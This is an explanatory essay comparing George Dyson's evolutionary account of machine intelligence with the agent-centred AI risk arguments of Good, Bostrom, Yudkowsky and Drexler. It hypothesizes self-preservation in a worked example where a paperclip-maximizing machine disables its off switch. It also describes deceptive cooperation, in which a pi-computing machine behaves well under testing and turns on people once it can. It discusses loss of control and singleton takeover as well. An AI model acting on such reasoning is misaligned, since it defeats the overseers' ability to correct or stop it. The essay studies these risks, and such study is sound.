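# George Dyson's evolutionary view of AI risk and the agent-centered arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky

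## From Butler and Wiener to Dyson's evolving software, 1863 to 2012

George Dyson (born 1953) is an American historian of technology who argues that machine intelligence is evolving across networks of computers, code, companies and people. On this view, no engineer designs the outcome and nobody decides to give up power. The danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, redirect or stop the machines that shape their lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warn of the same danger but expect it to come from an agent, a system that chooses actions by predicting how well they will serve its goals. If such a system were capable enough and had the wrong goals, people might be unable to stop it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published early versions of both arguments, and both he and Dyson looked back to a newspaper letter that Samuel Butler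 wrote in 1863.

Dyson grew up around the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, where his father, the physicist Freeman Dyson, worked and where engineers had built one of the first modern computers. His first book was about kayaks, and he gave the interview for Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* (1997) from a kayak repair workshop in Washington State. He does not claim to be a scientist and has called himself an amateur among professionals. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2000), a speech to university students, he said, "I'm not a futurist; I'm a historian." He looks for people who described the present correctly long ago, reasoning that they may also have foreseen a little of what comes next. A weakness of this method is that a historian who picks out the successful prophets learns little about how often such prophecies fail.

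The argument borrows two ideas from biology. Natural selection makes inherited traits more common when they help organisms leave more offspring. In symbiogenesis, simple organisms that have come to depend on each other merge into more complex ones. The Russian botanist Konstantin Merezhkovsky proposed symbiogenesis in 1909, in a country where lichens, partnerships of algae and fungi, covered much of the barren north. Most biologists outside Russia ignored or rejected the theory until Lynn Margulis revived it and won acceptance for it as an explanation of how plant and animal cells originated.

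### Butler's machines and Wiener's two warnings

Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, sent *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to The Press of Christchurch four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. He proposed that machines form a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals. In his account, usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. People keep and improve the machines that serve them and abandon the rest, so the watch might one day drive the clock to extinction. Butler's machines cannot reproduce without human help, and he thought this would keep them kind to people. People would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, well fed and perhaps better off than before.

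The letter closes with a call to destroy every machine at once. If readers find this impossible, Butler adds, then "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". It is hard to tell how much he was joking, but his test for servitude is a serious one. It is met once people can no longer do without their machines, even if no machine is hostile.

Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complained that many people dismissed Butler because they believed a machine could only give back what its makers had put into it. He answered with the example of a checkers program that used records of earlier games to adjust the weight it gave to factors such as the value and mobility of pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it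 could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener then argued that because machines work faster than people, an operator who can stop one may not learn in time that he needs to. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. Wiener also warned that a machine could do harm by pursuing a badly chosen purpose. A bottle factory with orders to maximize output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. A machine that had learned strategy from war games could win on points at the cost of the country's survival, if the scoring rules did not match what the country wanted. He concluded that people who start a process they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The two warnings depend on each other, because a badly chosen purpose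 does limited harm as long as someone can still intervene. Yudkowsky and Bostrom later built on the same gap between the stated purpose and the intended one.

Wiener's other warning is older and concerns organizations. In 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed Wiener's book *Cybernetics* and imagined a machine that could govern a state by predicting its people's behavior statistically. Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954) that such a machine was far too crude to seize power. He feared that a group of people would use it to control everyone else, or would govern by methods so narrow that a machine might as well have conceived them. He then extended the argument to organizations without computers, writing that when people are used as "cogs and levers and rods", it matters little that they are flesh and blood. Armies, bureaus, laboratories and corporations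 are machines in this sense, and they can follow a badly worded instruction as literally as any computer.

This second warning is much closer to Dyson's position, although Wiener described Butler's statements as figures of speech rather than science. Butler lacked a mechanism that somebody could run and watch, and Dyson believed he had found one in the Institute's archives.

### Barricelli's numerical organisms

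Nils Aall Barricelli (1912–1993), an Italian-Norwegian mathematician, came to the Institute in early 1953 to find out whether evolution could occur in a computer. *Digital Genesis* (2015), a history of the field, counts his runs of 1953 to 1956 as the first substantial experiments of their kind. The Institute did little to publicize them. Dyson suspects that its trustees, already uneasy about press reports of an "electronic brain", did not want to read about artificial life as well. The computer held 40,960 bits, about five kilobytes, and often broke down. An engineer's log entry for April 1953 records Barricelli's complaint that the machine was at fault rather than the code.

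Dyson (1997), in *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life*, a set of excerpts from his book, explains how the experiments worked. Barricelli set up a ring of 512 cells, each empty or holding an 8-bit number. He filled the ring with random numbers by drawing playing cards from a shuffled deck. The computer then produced successive generations by fixed copying rules. Each number, or "gene", moved to a new position that depended on the positions and values of certain other numbers. Barricelli chose the rules so that a gene could reproduce only when different genes were present. A second set of rules determined what happened when two different numbers landed in the same cell, and these collisions caused mutations.

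Groups of numbers that regenerated one another, which Barricelli called symbioorganisms, spread around the ring, while numbers without partners died out. Some groups exchanged genes with their neighbors, and some repaired themselves after he removed digits at random. Single-gene parasites also appeared in the first series and reproduced so quickly that they overran the more complex groups and halted evolution. Barricelli changed the rules so that parasites could reproduce no more than once per generation, which removed their advantage and sometimes turned them into useful partners.

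Stagnation was harder to prevent. Within a few hundred generations, a single simple variety would usually take over the whole ring. After that, collisions produced no new mutations, so nothing new could evolve. Barricelli responded by making the world less uniform. He applied different mutation rules in different sections, ran several rings in parallel under slightly different copying rules, and swapped stretches of 50 to 100 numbers between them every 200 or 500 generations. With these changes, the experiments ran for more than 5,000 generations.

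Most of the varieties that expanded came from gene exchange, although harmful mutations were far more frequent. Barricelli concluded that mutation and selection alone could not explain evolution and that symbiogenesis had to be added. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) still treats this as his main result. Partnerships were to be expected, because the copying rules made them a condition of survival. The success of gene exchange over mutation is more informative, since no rule required it. Selection did operate on code in these experiments, but it needed a good deal of help from Barricelli, who intervened from outside to restart evolution whenever it stopped.

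Barricelli wrote in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* that his numerical organisms "are not living", at least not in the usual sense of the word. He also saw that numbers which only reproduce will never be more than numbers, so in 1959 and 1960 he gave them a task, on an IBM 704 computer at New York University and then at Brookhaven National Laboratory. An interpreter program translated each organism's numbers into instructions for playing Tac-Tix, a simple board game on a 6-by-6 grid, and organisms that played better reproduced more. Over a first run of 2,300 generations, play improved slightly but measurably. Barricelli estimated that it would take about 10,000 generations, or 80 hours of machine time, to pass the level of someone playing for the first few times. On a larger computer in Manchester, play briefly reached that level in 1963 and then made no further progress. Barricelli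 blamed limits on machine time and on the number of instructions his organisms could use.

### From operating systems to advertising

Barricelli's program struggled to match a beginner at a children's game, so it offers limited support for a theory of global intelligence. Dyson answers that Barricelli's digital world was too small and that engineers have been enlarging it ever since.

Dyson's history in *Darwin Among the Machines* follows the pattern of symbiogenesis, in which working parts combine into larger working parts. A writer produces a book much sooner by combining words and sentences than by shuffling letters, and Dyson thinks software grew in the same way. Basic machine instructions combined into subroutines, and subroutines into languages and programs. By the 1960s there were operating systems, the programs that manage a computer and run its other programs. IBM's OS/360 had just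 under 400,000 instructions on its first release in 1966 and about 2 million by the early 1970s. A language did well if many machines could run it. Machines did well if they ran the successful languages, and died out if they stayed tied to a dead language or a failing operating system.

Cheap microprocessors then multiplied the number of computers that could host code, and people carried it between them on floppy disks. Networks removed the delay of moving disks by hand. Dyson observes that companies came and went in these decades while successful code survived them. This matters for the question of control because it suggests that no company fully owns or directs what lasts in the computer industry.

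Dyson told Salon that the emerging intelligence includes people, because the network would not run for a minute without all of them sitting at their desks. He did not find this especially comforting. For single-celled organisms, he said, the arrival of multicellular life "was the end of freedom", and he thought people were already at that stage. He worried less about machines becoming too intelligent than about people becoming less intelligent as they had less and less need to think. The blog post *Global Intelligence* quotes the book's introduction, which names three players in the game of life, "human beings, nature, and machines". Dyson writes there that he sides with nature but suspects that nature sides with the machines.

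Fifteen years later, he thought events had supported his view. In *A Universe of Self-Replicating Code*, Dyson (2012) describes visiting the Institute's basement in 2005. The room where engineers had started building the computer in 1946 had become the Institute's main server room. There he found a powerful server used only to inspect incoming data and keep out self-replicating code, which Barricelli had tried to create at the Institute.

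In the talk, Dyson used the example of the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when prices on American financial markets collapsed and recovered within minutes as automated programs traded with one another. He said a person could have gone out for coffee and missed the loss of a billion dollars and the return of nearly all of it. He took the episode as a sign of a large traffic between machines that people notice only when money disappears, and he was struck more by the speed of the recovery than by the crash. The episode supports Wiener's argument better than Barricelli's. It showed machinery running faster than its owners could follow, which was Wiener's point about the operator who learns too late, but nothing in it required one generation of programs to inherit anything from another.

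The motive is advertising. Nuclear weapons design and codebreaking had driven the first computers, and by 2012, Dyson argued, most code existed to gather an audience and deliver it to whoever would pay. He suggested that AdWords, Google's system for selling advertisements, was probably the most powerful algorithm in the world. Butler had reached a similar idea by 1901, in notes for a sequel to his novel *Erewhon*. This is a more useful addition than the flash crash, because it identifies something in the human world that decides which programs multiply. (In *Possible Minds*, seven years later, Dyson would shift his attention from code to the networks that carry it.)

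### Does software really evolve?

Dyson considers the objection that people design software, that programs do not breed, and that no blind environment selects them from random variants. He replies that a program corresponds to a molecule of DNA, not to an organism, and that DNA also needs a cell to copy it.

George Dyson's reply rests on his father Freeman's hypothesis that life began twice. One kind of early creature had a metabolism but could not make exact copies of itself, and another could copy itself but had no metabolism. The second kind may have started as parasites of the first. In George Dyson's version, electronic hardware supplies the metabolism, and code is the replicator that has infected it.

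This answers half the objection, because if dependence on a host disqualified code, it would also disqualify DNA. The other half still stands, because programmers write programs, whereas nobody wrote the first genes.

Yudkowsky offered a stricter test in a blog post. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, was not writing about Dyson. His target was a prediction by Perry Metzger that selection must continue wherever competitors with limited resources can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asked how much selection, and turned to an equation named after the geneticist George Price:

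change in average trait = covariance (relative fitness, trait) + correction for imperfect copying

Relative fitness is the number of copies an individual leaves, divided by the average for the population. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The correction accounts for whatever offspring do not inherit.

A small example shows how much the correction matters. A population has equal numbers of two types, with trait values of 0 and 10, so the average is 5. Each member of the first type leaves one copy and each member of the second leaves three, so their relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5. The covariance is the average of fitness times trait, 7.5, minus the product of the two averages, 5, which gives 2.5. If copying is exact, the correction is zero and the average rises from 5 to 7.5, then to 9 after another round. If copies instead average 5 whatever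 their parent's value, selection still favors the second type, but the correction is minus 2.5 and the average stays at 5.

Yudkowsky concluded that competition and replication are not enough to produce complex adaptations. Several conditions must hold together over many generations. The table shows how these conditions apply to programs and companies.

| Condition | Programs | Companies |
|---|---|---|
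| They replicate | Yes, with machines doing the copying | Rarely, when one firm spins off another |
| Their traits vary | Yes, mostly because programmers write new versions | Yes |
| Some leave many more copies than others | Yes, by factors of millions | Weakly; firms differ more in survival than in offspring |
| The same traits keep aiding replication | Plausibly, such as compatibility or advertising income | In part, since incompetent firms fail |
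| Offspring inherit traits faithfully over the long run | Yes, wherever programmers reuse code | Poorly |
| New arrivals often make up much of the population | Yes | Slowly |

Companies do not meet the conditions for natural selection, mainly because they do not pass on their traits accurately. Much of a firm's character comes from its senior officers, and Yudkowsky points out that chief executives cannot divide like cells. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation, which is accurate enough for a gene with a 3% advantage to last the 768 generations it needs to spread. Companies have had at most ten generations. Bankruptcy removes bad firms, but that does not make later firms better, just as the explosion of short-lived stars does not make later stars last longer.

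Programs do far better, and in the right setting they can meet every condition. Thomas Ray's Tierra was a simulated computer full of short programs that copied themselves while its operating system introduced random errors. Offspring inherited the errors, and *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life* states that Tierra reproduces exactly the conditions Darwin described. Later experiments with self-replicating programs have gone further. Outside the laboratory, computer viruses come close to meeting the conditions.

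Ordinary software is the difficult case and the one Dyson cares about most. Price's equation applies whatever the source of variation, so a difference that a programmer planned counts as much as a random one. If useful programs get copied and useless ones do not, selection is occurring. But Yudkowsky's point about the design of companies applies here too. People work out complicated new features by thinking, and the market only determines whether the result survives. Dyson reports that OS/360 took five thousand programmer-years to write and debug, which is evidence against his view. Selection can explain why some operating systems spread and others vanished, but it explains much less about how any of them came to work.

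Loss of control may depend mainly on how widely machines and software spread. Butler's machines multiplied because people found each of them useful, and nobody chose the dependence that followed. The same could be true of software that thousands of engineers designed carefully, since each engineer controls only a part of it and not what the whole industry comes to rely on. Dyson's argument still holds in this form, though it owes more to Butler's account of usefulness than to Barricelli's numbers.

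Companies may not need inheritance either. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that a firm's successful idea can spread without reproduction because other firms copy it. Another pointed out that a single round of selection can be enough to do great harm. In his example, one of many tiny self-copying machines has a fault in the circuit that should switch off its replication, and its descendants overrun everything without acquiring any new abilities. A profitable business practice, such as leaving trades to programs too fast to supervise, could similarly spread through an industry by imitation. But imitation and one round of selection cannot build intricate new machinery, which takes either a long line of faithful copies or an intelligent designer. Yudkowsky's fears about AI concern the intelligent designer.

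## The argument from a powerful agent with the wrong goals, 1965 to 2015

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. History of Information credits him with originating the concept of the technological singularity in that paper. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

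Good had earlier stated the condition differently, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He expected the explosion to end in either utopia or human extermination, and thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Docility and a good aim are separate safeguards, because people can switch off a docile machine even if its aim is bad, and may not need to switch off a machine whose aim is good. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argue that the first safeguard depends on the second, because a sufficiently capable machine with the wrong aim has reasons not to stay docile.

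### Expected utility and four premises

Both writers take their picture of an agent from decision theory. An agent has beliefs, which give each possible outcome of an action a probability, and goals, which give each outcome a value, or utility. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the outcome)

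The formula does not determine what the values are. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, traces this point to David Hume, who observed in 1739 that writers slip from describing how the world is to asserting how it ought to be. Yudkowsky argues that if one mind prefers a galaxy of strange, happy creatures to a galaxy of paperclips, a slightly different mind could prefer the paperclips, and no amount of knowledge about the world would correct that preference.

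The main statements of the argument are Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter titled *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It rests on four premises:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (orthogonality).
2. Most final goals make it useful to survive and to acquire resources (instrumental convergence).
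3. AI may improve so quickly that one system gains a decisive lead over all others.
4. Giving a machine goals that match what people value (value loading) is hard, and there may be only one try.

Bostrom (2012) set out orthogonality and instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*, before the book appeared. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the book, stresses that the orthogonality thesis depends on this narrow definition. That definition lets Bostrom sidestep an old objection, that a truly rational being would recognize moral truths and act on them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and a machine's power comes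 from excellent planning.

Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible. It gives a reason not to count on intelligence to supply good goals, but no reason to think that engineers will build a machine with bad ones. Bostrom also makes a claim about value loading, that a machine devoted to calculating the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare.

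A small calculation shows how instrumental convergence works. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make paperclips. It expects to make 100 if left running, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off before it makes any. Disabling the off switch would remove that risk and use up material for 5 clips, so it would raise the machine's expected output from 80 clips to 95.

leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80

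disable the switch: 1 × 95 = 95

The machine disables the switch without needing malice, fear of death or a built-in wish to survive. Given what it gives up by disabling the switch, it would do the same whenever the chance of shutdown was above 5%.

The result depends on the machine's other goals and its situation. If its goals counted tampering with the switch as a loss of more than 15 clips, it would leave the switch alone. It would also leave the switch alone if it could finish the work before anyone reached it, since tampering would then gain nothing. Bostrom therefore limits the claim about survival to goals that extend some way into the future, and says that convergence holds for a wide range of goals and situations, but not all.

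Even a modest goal may be unsafe. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking its count to raise the probability that it was correct, acquiring more resources for each round of tests. Each check is worth less than the last, but the machine continues as long as it has nothing better to do and the checks use up nothing it values.

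### The speed of improvement

Yudkowsky's case for a decisive lead relies on an analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Whether the chain reaction grew or died out depended on the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an AI that improves its own design, comparing an average of 0.9994 further improvements per improvement with an average of 1.0006. In the first case, one improvement leads to about 1,700 in total before the process dies out. In the second, the expected number per round doubles about every 1,155 rounds, without limit. A tiny change in the AI could therefore turn slow progress into explosive growth.

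The arithmetic is sound, but it leaves open whether AI research has a comparable number, and what that number is. Yudkowsky also pointed to human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet people went from caves to skyscrapers in a very short time by evolutionary standards. He admitted that he could not calculate this precisely, though he thought sharp jumps were most likely. He argued for planning for a sudden jump because such a plan should still be useful if progress is slow, while a plan that relies on slow progress could fail completely if a jump occurs.

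Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, was more guarded about dates. He was replying to a question about machines that think, which the website Edge put to many thinkers that year. He called machines very bad at thinking outside narrow domains, and recommended spreading probability widely over when superintelligence would arrive. But he expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to be quicker than the step from the AI of 2015 to human level. This forecast does not require a jump within days, though a lead of months could be decisive if progress were fast enough in that time.

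### Smiling faces and the single try

Yudkowsky's answer to the same Edge question illustrates value loading. Programmers show a learning system examples of happy, smiling people, labeled as valuable. At first the system makes people smile, and the programmers conclude that the method works. When it becomes intelligent enough to invent molecular manufacturing, it covers the universe with microscopic smiley faces, because they match what it learned to value and take far fewer resources to produce than happy people.

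Yudkowsky had used this example in the 2008 chapter against Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had proposed in 2001 that machines learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language and then treat that happiness as their deepest goal. Yudkowsky compared this to a story, which he noted may be apocryphal, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. A neural network classified all its test photographs correctly but failed in the field, because the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and it had learned to recognize clouds. Hibbard replied that the comparison does not apply to reinforcement learning in general, where a system keeps receiving rewards and penalties as it acts. He had by then replaced his proposal with one in which people's expressed agreement also shapes what the machine counts as happiness. Continued feedback would catch many errors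 like the tank network's, but it would help less against a system that had become able to control the feedback.

*Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, lists several methods he considered for loading values into an AI. Programmers could write the values down, reward the system for acting on them, or let it acquire them through experience, as people do. They could give it temporary goals and replace these once it understood the world better. They could also breed digital agents and select the ones with desirable values. This last method resembles Barricelli's experiments with game-playing numbers. Its weakness is that selection favors whatever passes the test, whether or not the test captures what the breeder wanted.

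The same guide quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom's superintelligence is a master manipulator, and manipulating people well requires understanding what they consider moral. Davis argued that if the machine understands human morality, making it follow that morality should not be very difficult. He suggested that programmers could name some admirable people who have died and tell the machine not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

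Davis is right that understanding morality is part of the intelligence Bostrom assumes, so Bostrom cannot count it as an extra difficulty. The remaining difficulty is timing. A simple system cannot represent a concept such as disapproval well enough to have it as a goal. An advanced system can, but by then it is pursuing some other goal, and changing that goal would make it less likely to be achieved. Value loading would have to happen between these two stages. Davis's proposal becomes much stronger if a system can understand human concepts before it pursues goals of its own, and nothing in the four premises rules this out.

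The idea of a single try also depends on good behavior being weak evidence of good goals. A machine whose goal is to compute decimals of pi would cooperate with people while cooperation produced more decimals. Bostrom warned that its behavior would change at once if it could produce more by destroying the human species. Tests run while it was cooperating could not easily distinguish it from a machine that valued people.

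### One winner or many agents

The argument that a capable agent would be dangerous relies on orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the difficulty of value loading, but not on a decisive lead. A thousand equally capable machines could all have the wrong goals and reasons to disable their off switches. The decisive lead is needed only to conclude also that one machine would end up in charge of everything. Bostrom calls a world with a single unchallenged decision-maker a singleton.

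The lead also affects how many tries people get. If rivals can contain a machine that goes wrong, its designers may be able to learn from the failure and build a better one. If nothing can contain it, they get no second try after a serious failure. Rivals also change what a machine has reason to do. An agent might make keeping agreements a real goal, and let others inspect it, because otherwise nobody would make deals with it. Bostrom conceded that competition among superintelligent agents complicates instrumental convergence in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend".

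Critics who call this a "single-agent" theory of AI risk are describing only one part of it. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004), published ten years before *Superintelligence*, describes a disaster with no dominant agent. In it, Bostrom argued against trusting evolution to keep producing things worth having. He claimed that past progress gives little assurance against the outcomes he described, though he did not predict them.

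In his first scenario, people copy their minds into computers. Engineers then learn to separate a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so standards spread. A copied mind first rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts, later rents a language module, and finally hands its personal decisions to a professional decision-making module. Minds that insist on doing everything themselves lose ground to more efficient competitors. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with no conscious beings to benefit from it.

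Consciousness survives in the second scenario, but play, love, art and conversation disappear because endless dull work pays better. Population growth makes both outcomes more likely. Incomes have risen for two centuries partly because people reproduce slowly and choose to have few children. A digital mind could copy itself almost instantly, and copying could continue until average income fell to the cost of running one more copy.

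Yudkowsky's 2007 objection to the idea that corporations evolve does not apply to these digital minds, because they would pass on their traits almost perfectly. The trade in modules resembles the merging of parts, an idea Dyson took from Barricelli, although in Bostrom's version merging destroys the minds involved.

Bostrom considered two responses. The first, preventing harmful variants from arising, would probably fail, since new combinations of modules have unpredictable effects and some people would willingly give up leisure for an advantage. The second is to change which variants succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that keep the activities people value. He did not think an unregulated market would do this. More efficient agents might steal from the others or buy favorable laws, values might drift over generations, and everyone might leave others to pay for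 preserving a valuable way of life.

A country could not safely adopt the policy alone. Suppose two powers start with equal wealth, and one grows at 5% a year while the other accepts 4% to protect what it values. The slower-growing power holds about 28% of their combined wealth after a century and less than 1% after five centuries. Selection would then be operating again, this time among countries. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors to take advantage of its restraint.

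The singleton is thus both Bostrom's remedy for competition and the outcome to fear from a misaligned superintelligence. It could be a democratic world government, an alliance, a dictatorship, a machine, or even a shared moral code strong enough to enforce itself. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, says that singletons can be good, bad or neutral. The 2004 paper warns that creating one could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. *The Polarity Problem*, a later paper on the same choice, suggests that a world with several superintelligences is likely to be safer, because people are less likely to lose their power in it. Rival machines may check one another for a while, which helps against a hostile agent, but over longer periods their rivalry is the selection pressure that Bostrom feared.

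*Superintelligence* kept both concerns. Bostrom included networks and organizations among the possible paths to superintelligence, alongside AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement and brain-computer interfaces. He thought many people might improve the internet's search tools, software agents and protocols over many years until these formed a more unified intelligence, which is close to what Dyson had proposed in 1997. He found this more plausible than the internet simply waking up one day, which he thought implausible.

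The book also has a chapter on multipolar outcomes, in which no single power takes over. If machines can do human work cheaply, wages could fall below what a person needs to live, and people would depend on income from property. Bostrom compared workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States collapsed once cars and tractors replaced them. Butler had expected machines to treat people as people treat horses and had found this fairly reassuring, but the comparison is less reassuring if people's work is no longer needed.

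Yudkowsky did not assume that a designer would understand the machine. In a draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) described a path to catastrophe in which researchers accumulate working algorithms, much as natural selection accumulates mutations, until they produce an AI they wrongly believe will be friendly. He also considered whether, in a world with many AI projects, it might be enough for most of them to build safe systems. This works only if one unsafe system cannot do worldwide damage, and he thought no policy could make that true or false. He and Dyson could agree about how such a machine came to exist, but Yudkowsky expected the process to produce an agent with goals, while Dyson expected a larger system in which no part holds the goal.

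### Drexler's services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI would take the form of an agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, starts from how companies make AI, with researchers developing systems to perform tasks such as translation. Some of those tasks are part of AI research, so automating them speeds up the development of further systems. Good's intelligence explosion could then happen across an industry of tools and laboratories, without any machine rewriting itself. Drexler called the end point comprehensive AI services. In this model, society could have superintelligent abilities in nearly every field, including developing new services, and agents would be one product among many.

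Drexler also used one of Bostrom's premises to argue against another. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, then a highly intelligent system can have a small, bounded goal, such as translating one document with a fixed amount of computing. Such a goal provides little reason to acquire resources or resist shutdown. The example of the machine with 32 paperclips partly answers this argument, since it shows that a goal that sounds small can have no natural end. But that machine is allowed to keep acting until it is certain. A service that stops after one attempt and is not rewarded for certainty does not have this problem. The main question is then whether engineering and incentives will lead people to build systems with such limits and leave the limits in place.

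Drexler conceded that services would make it easier to build dangerous agents, would strengthen malicious users, and could be addictive. In *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, Alexander (2019) considered services potentially safer and easier to control, but still worried about misuse and the possible return of agents. Commercial demand is another reason to expect agents. A collection of services can do everything the productive economy needs, but an owner who simply wants more money would pay a great deal for a system that could pursue that aim with little supervision. Even *Comprehensive AI Services*, a short entry on Drexler's approach, describes agency as optional, so customers may still choose it.

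The economist Robin Hanson replied in the post *How lumpy AI services?* (2019). A decisive lead is unlikely if ability comes in many small pieces that thousands of firms can supply, but one firm could hold most of what matters if it comes in a few large pieces. Drexler's report contained little about large general-purpose models, which learn from broad data and can then do many different tasks. These models are lumpier than a separate system for each job. Drexler discussed them four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, where he still treated general intelligence as something a flexible system of services can have.

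These replies mostly concern services that somebody misuses or turns into agents. Bostrom's outsourcing scenario raises a different problem for Drexler, because every module in it does what its customer ordered. The customers lose control through the combined effect of their purchases, and limiting each service's goals would not prevent this.

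## Control without a controller: Dyson and Possible Minds, 2015 to 2020

When Edge asked its contributors about machines that think, Dyson (2015) wrote about control in *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about superintelligence and its values. Dyson thought people should worry less about digital computers running their lives and more about analog ones. He argued that no single machine that follows its program step by step would ever think as people do, because creative thought requires the ability to make mistakes and abandon logic. A network of such machines might, he thought, since the brain shows that networks can learn to think.

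### The traffic map

In ordinary usage, a digital computer works with whole numbers and separate steps, while an analog computer works with quantities that vary continuously. In *The Third Law*, Dyson (2019) illustrates the difference with two ways of finding the middle of a road. One person measures the width and halves the number. Another stretches a string across the road and folds the string in half. Dyson himself uses "analog" more broadly, to mean computation carried by the connections and signal rates of a whole network, with no program that specifies what the whole does. The network's parts can be digital, just as engineers built the first digital computers from vacuum tubes left over from analog electronics.

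Dyson argues that living things store and copy instructions in a digital code, DNA, but control their behavior with nervous systems. Being able to change an instruction by changing one symbol is useful over generations, but it would be a handicap in controlling an animal from one millisecond to the next, when the system has to tolerate errors.

Dyson's main example of analog control is a traffic map. Drivers get the map free, and in exchange their cars send the service their speed and position. The service uses this data to show delays on the map, and drivers choose their routes accordingly. Their choices change the traffic, which in turn changes the map. The map began as a record of traffic but now directs it, and no model of the whole exists apart from the traffic itself.

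Some invented numbers show what this means. Suppose 1,000 drivers an hour can take a highway or a side road. The highway takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it, and the side road takes 25 minutes plus one minute for every 25 cars. Without the map, everyone takes the highway and spends 40 minutes there. With it, drivers switch until both routes take equally long:

highway: 20 + 750 ÷ 50 = 35 minutes

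side road: 25 + 250 ÷ 25 = 35 minutes

Every driver saves five minutes, and 250 cars an hour pass the people living on the side road. No driver, programmer or official chose that number. It results from distributed control, in which no part of the system contains the plan.

The company that runs the map could still remove the side road from it, and a town could order the company to do so, so this is not yet loss of control. Dyson (2019), in *Childhood's End*, an essay for New Year's Day, blurs the difference between such a case and loss of control. He writes that "No one is at the controls", but also that new gatekeepers rule a growing part of the world by controlling the flow of information. Both statements can be true if the gatekeepers can push the system in some direction but cannot choose where it ends up. Even then, a government can hold the gatekeepers responsible because they can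 influence the system.

Dyson applies the same reasoning to search engines, which start by mapping what people mean and come to shape it, and to social networks, which start as records of friendships and become the place where people conduct them. In *Analogia* (2020), quoted at length in The Marginalian's *Trees, Whales, and Our Digital Future*, he fits these cases into a history of four epochs. People first made tools by hand, then machines made other machines, then digital codes copied themselves. In the fourth, people are still in the loop but no longer in control, and they blame "the algorithm" without realizing that no identifiable algorithm is in charge.

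*Analogia* also compares the search engine to a dictionary, which catalogs a language and over time defines it. The comparison makes the mechanism clearer but less alarming, because dictionaries have never stopped people from using words as they please. The danger depends largely on whether people can ignore or change the system, and Dyson says little about how to tell.

### Three laws and a loophole

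*The Third Law* was Dyson's contribution to a collection of 25 essays edited by the literary agent John Brockman, Brockman (2019), in *Possible Minds*, in which many of the writers respond to Wiener. Dyson sets out three laws of artificial intelligence:

1. An effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. Dyson credits this to the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby.
2. A complex system is its own simplest complete description. He credits this to the mathematician John von Neumann.
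3. A system simple enough to understand will not be complicated enough to behave intelligently, and a system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand.

Dyson points out a loophole in the last law, which is that people can build something that works without understanding it. Some people might still find the law comforting, since it seems to postpone intelligent machines until somebody understands intelligence. Dyson says that no amount of supervision by programmers and ethical advisers can close the loophole. He concludes that "Provably 'good' AI is a myth" and that people's relationship with true AI will rest on faith.

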